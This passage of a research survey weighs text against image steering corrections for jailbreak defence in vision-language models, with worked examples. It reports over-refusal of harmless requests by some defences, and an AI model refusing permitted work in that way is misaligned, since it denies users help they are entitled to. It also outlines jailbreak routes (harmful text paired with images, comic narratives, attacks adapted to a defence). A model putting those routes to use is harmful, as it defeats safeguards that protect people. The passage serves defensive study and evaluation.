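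The most useful result for choosing weights comes from a test that paired a safe image with a harmful typed request. Jiang and colleagues adjusted only image tokens, yet the share of requests that the same model did not refuse fell from 66.5% to 7.4%. The modality to correct is therefore not always the one that carries the harm. If the image keeps the model from refusing, reducing the image's influence can restore the text safeguards, as CMRM did in another LLaVA model.

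This improvement reflects mostly more explicit refusals rather than fewer harmful answers. The main paper describes the fall from 66.5% to 7.4% as a fall in harmfulness, but the supplementary results show that it was measured by searching for stock refusal phrases. GPT-4o classified only 4.7% of the answers as harmful before DTR and 3.1% after. Across the 977 test requests, harmful answers therefore fell from about 46 to about 30, while answers without a recognisable refusal fell by nearly 580.

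DTR also cannot defend against a harmful typed request without a picture, because there are no image tokens to reweight. It has some effect on general ability as well. On MM-Vet, the LLaVA model's score for recognising objects did not change, but its mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8, which Jiang and colleagues call negligible.

Weighting each image token separately may harm a model's understanding of an image less than reducing every token's weight equally. When the researchers gave every image token a weight of 0.3, the model described a burning building as a cosy scene with a fireplace. With DTR, which weights tokens separately, it described the fire correctly. But it also mentioned a fire extinguisher, which the researchers had counted as an error when the model did so under a uniform weight of 0.5. One picture is too little evidence to establish how well DTR preserves a model's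 understanding of images.

### When a stronger correction is not safer

Weights are harder to choose because a stronger correction doesn't always make a model safer. Wu and colleagues found that, on average, attack success in LLaVA-OV fell quickly as they increased the steering strength to about 0.05, then levelled off, but individual answers changed unpredictably. In response to one request for help with a theft, the model gave a more detailed harmful answer at a strength of 0.03, changed the subject at 0.06, gave unsafe content again at 0.07 and refused at 0.08. Doubling the weight on images may therefore make some answers less safe.

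Their defence, AutoSteer, uses the same threshold and steering strength for text and images. In principle, its detector's score could set the steering strength, but most scores were close to 0 or 1, so the detector works more like a switch. When Wu and colleagues removed the detector and steered every input, attack success with toxic images in Chameleon was 29.3%, compared with 43.7% with the detector. AutoSteer's weakness there is therefore partly due to the detector missing many toxic images, which a higher steering strength for images would not fix.

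The researchers trained LLaVA-OV's steering component on 3,000 additional toxic images, so the model's much better result for images is not a fair comparison with Chameleon's. The result also doesn't show that one gate protects both modalities equally well without training on harmful images.

An image correction may even need to go in opposite directions for different versions or settings of one model. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, adding a blank image made InternVL3.5-8B refuse less often with reasoning off, but more often with it on. The image also made the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B much stricter and the Thinking version much looser. Copying an image correction from one of these versions to the other would make the second version's problem worse.

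The choice of neutral image matters much less. Across the 22 settings in that study, the effects of one ordinary photograph and a blank image had a correlation of 0.97. But neither effect measures how large a correction harmful images need, because text and images can have separate refusal boundaries.

The text safeguards may also be the weaker ones. *SafeSteer* (2026) warns in its limitations section that aligning images with text can make the whole model less robust if its text safety is worse than its visual safety. GPT-4o may have been such a model, because in Ford and colleagues' study it refused typed prompts much less often than prompts with images. Moving its image activations closer to those for text could have weakened its stronger image safeguards.

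### The cost to harmless requests

Over-refusal is the main reason not to use the strongest possible correction for both modalities, which would be the best choice if only attack success mattered. Fu and colleagues measured how often a model refused harmless requests with and without CARE. With CARE, the refusal rate rose from zero to 1.6% and 2.5% on two ordinary image benchmarks and stayed at zero on a third. On OR-Bench, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, it rose from 15.09% to 21.9%, or about 90 more refusals across the 1,319 requests in the benchmark's hard set.

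Fu and colleagues call this increase moderate in their supplement, but it is an increase of almost half, and they do not show how it depends on the weights. OR-Bench consists of typed requests, so it is a poor guide to how CARE treats harmless questions about alarming pictures, where a heavier image correction would probably do the most damage.

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested such a case by asking 18 models to describe 1,200 images containing harmful written instructions and 1,200 containing harmless ones. The user asks only for a description, perhaps to help someone whose message mentions self-harm. Ren and colleagues consider the best response a "safe completion", which describes the image and warns about the harmful content without spreading it. The table shows the results for six of the models, none of them current.

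| Model | Harmless text: refused | Harmful text: refused | Harmful text: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

GPT-4.1 refused most requests to describe harmful text, while GPT-5 almost always answered directly. GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate of safe completion, at just 12.9%.

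The last two columns probably overlap, since Ren and colleagues judged refusals and safe completions with separate instructions and acknowledge that some answers count as both. The two rates are so similar for GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano that many of their "refusals" may have been helpful answers with a warning, while GPT-4.1's refusals were almost all unhelpful.

The benchmark is also strict about direct answers. Repeating a one-line harmful request is much less dangerous than explaining how to carry it out, so GPT-5's low rate of safe completion does not mean it gave dangerous help in most cases. The images contain only rendered text, so the results may not apply to photographs.

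There is no obvious way to get more safe completions by adjusting steering strength. A safe completion, such as describing a picture while withholding part of its content, falls between a refusal and a full answer, and a model probably has to learn to give one through training.

Defences that work through instructions can reduce a model's usefulness even more. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested three defences against jailbreaks that use comics. Two of them, AdaShield and AsD, greatly reduced attack success in most models, but they also raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 80% in several, including two versions of Qwen3-VL. In the third, the model reviews its answer and revises it only if it finds harm. This caused little over-refusal but gave the weakest protection.

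### Can a correction leave harmless inputs alone?

If a correction had no effect on harmless inputs, its weight would matter much less. This is the aim of NullSteer, which Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, tested on three older models. They changed each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta P h$$

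The matrix $P$ removes every direction that appears in a sample of harmless activations. The matrix $\Delta$ converts what is left into a push towards refusal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. For a harmless activation from the sample, $Ph$ is zero, so the activation stays the same however large $\lambda$ is.

For example, suppose all the sampled harmless activations have a second number of zero, such as (2, 0) and (5, 0). $P$ then keeps only the second number. A harmful activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which $\Delta$ turns into a push towards refusal. Another harmless activation, (7, 0), becomes (0, 0) and gets no push. But an unfamiliar harmless photo might produce (3, 1), which becomes (0, 1) and gets a quarter as much push as the harmful input.

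The guarantee therefore covers only harmless inputs that resemble the sample. Zhu and colleagues found that performance on general tests stopped improving once the sample contained about eight inputs. Eight activations span at most eight directions in a space of thousands, so the correction can still act in almost all of them. Activations from a much larger sample could span every direction, and $P$ would then remove the whole correction. So in practice the method also keeps directions that harmless inputs use only slightly, which makes its effect on those inputs small instead of zero.

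NullSteer slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, where a higher score means fewer such refusals, MiniGPT-4's score rose from 87.6 to 87.8, LLaVA-1.5's from 98.0 to 98.8 and Qwen2-VL's from 73.6 to 74.5. With unlimited perturbations to the image, NullSteer reduced attack success from 53.6% to 7.3% in MiniGPT-4 and from 76.4% to 13.3% in Qwen2-VL.

But these results do not isolate the benefit of protecting harmless directions. ASTRA, which has no such constraint, did almost as well on XSTest, with scores of 87.6, 98.8 and 74.0. Zhu and colleagues tested removing parts of the training objective, but not removing $P$. Since XSTest's requests are typed, a better test would compare results with and without $P$ on harmless questions about dangerous-looking pictures.

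NullSteer applies one transformation to activations that already combine text and images, so it has no separate weights for each. MoRAS also avoids fixed weights, by adjusting the steering strength to the estimated risk of the whole input. Neither method has to decide how much to correct each modality, but both depend on how reliably they can recognise harmless inputs.

### Which attacks should the weights anticipate?

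Even with perfect measurements of each correction's effect, a developer would need to decide which attacks matter most. In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed 80% of the time in text and 60% in images, and the developer can remove a total of 40 percentage points. Policy A removes all 40 points from text. Policy B removes 30 from text and 10 from images.

| Policy | Attack success in text | Attack success in images | Overall, if 90% of attacks are textual | If attackers choose the weaker modality |
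|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Suppose 40% of text attacks and 60% of image attacks succeed under policy A, while 50% of both succeed under policy B. If 90% of attacks are textual and stay that way, the overall attack success rate under policy A is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is better than policy B's 0.5. But if attackers notice that image attacks work better and all switch to them, the rate under policy A rises to 0.6. Under policy B it stays at 0.5 because both kinds of attack are equally likely to succeed.

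The choice depends on how many attackers switch. If a share $q$ of them always use the weaker modality and the rest keep the original mixture, policy A's attack success is

$$0.42(1-q) + 0.6q = 0.42 + 0.18q$$

This exceeds 0.5 when $q$ is more than about 44%, so policy A is better against mostly casual misuse and policy B is better against attackers who test several approaches. If no one switches, policy A is better as long as more than half of the attacks are textual.

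Records of past attacks can help estimate the mixture, but they are less useful for predicting who will switch, because they describe what people tried against the old safeguards and a new defence changes which attacks work. Tests in which attackers know about the defence are more informative. In a test by DTR's developers, attacks optimised against the defence raised the attack success rate on 50 inputs from 12% to 18%. The same attacks raised it from 32% to 68% in the undefended model.

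Counting refusals of harmless requests can again change which policy is better. Suppose every 10-point cut in attack success makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests in the same modality. The model then refuses an extra 4% of harmless text requests under policy A, compared with 3% of text requests and 1% of image requests under policy B. If 80% of harmless requests are typed, that adds 3.2 refusals per 100 harmless requests under policy A and 2.6 under policy B. If 80% include images, it adds 0.8 under policy A and 1.4 under policy B. A developer therefore needs to know how both harmless users and attackers divide their requests between text and images.

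The example also ignores that correcting one modality can affect attacks through the other. DTR adjusted only image tokens but made a model refuse many more harmful typed requests, and CARE's text correction protected against perturbed images. Before comparing policies, a developer has to measure each correction's effect on every type of attack, including those whose harm lies only in the combination of text and image.
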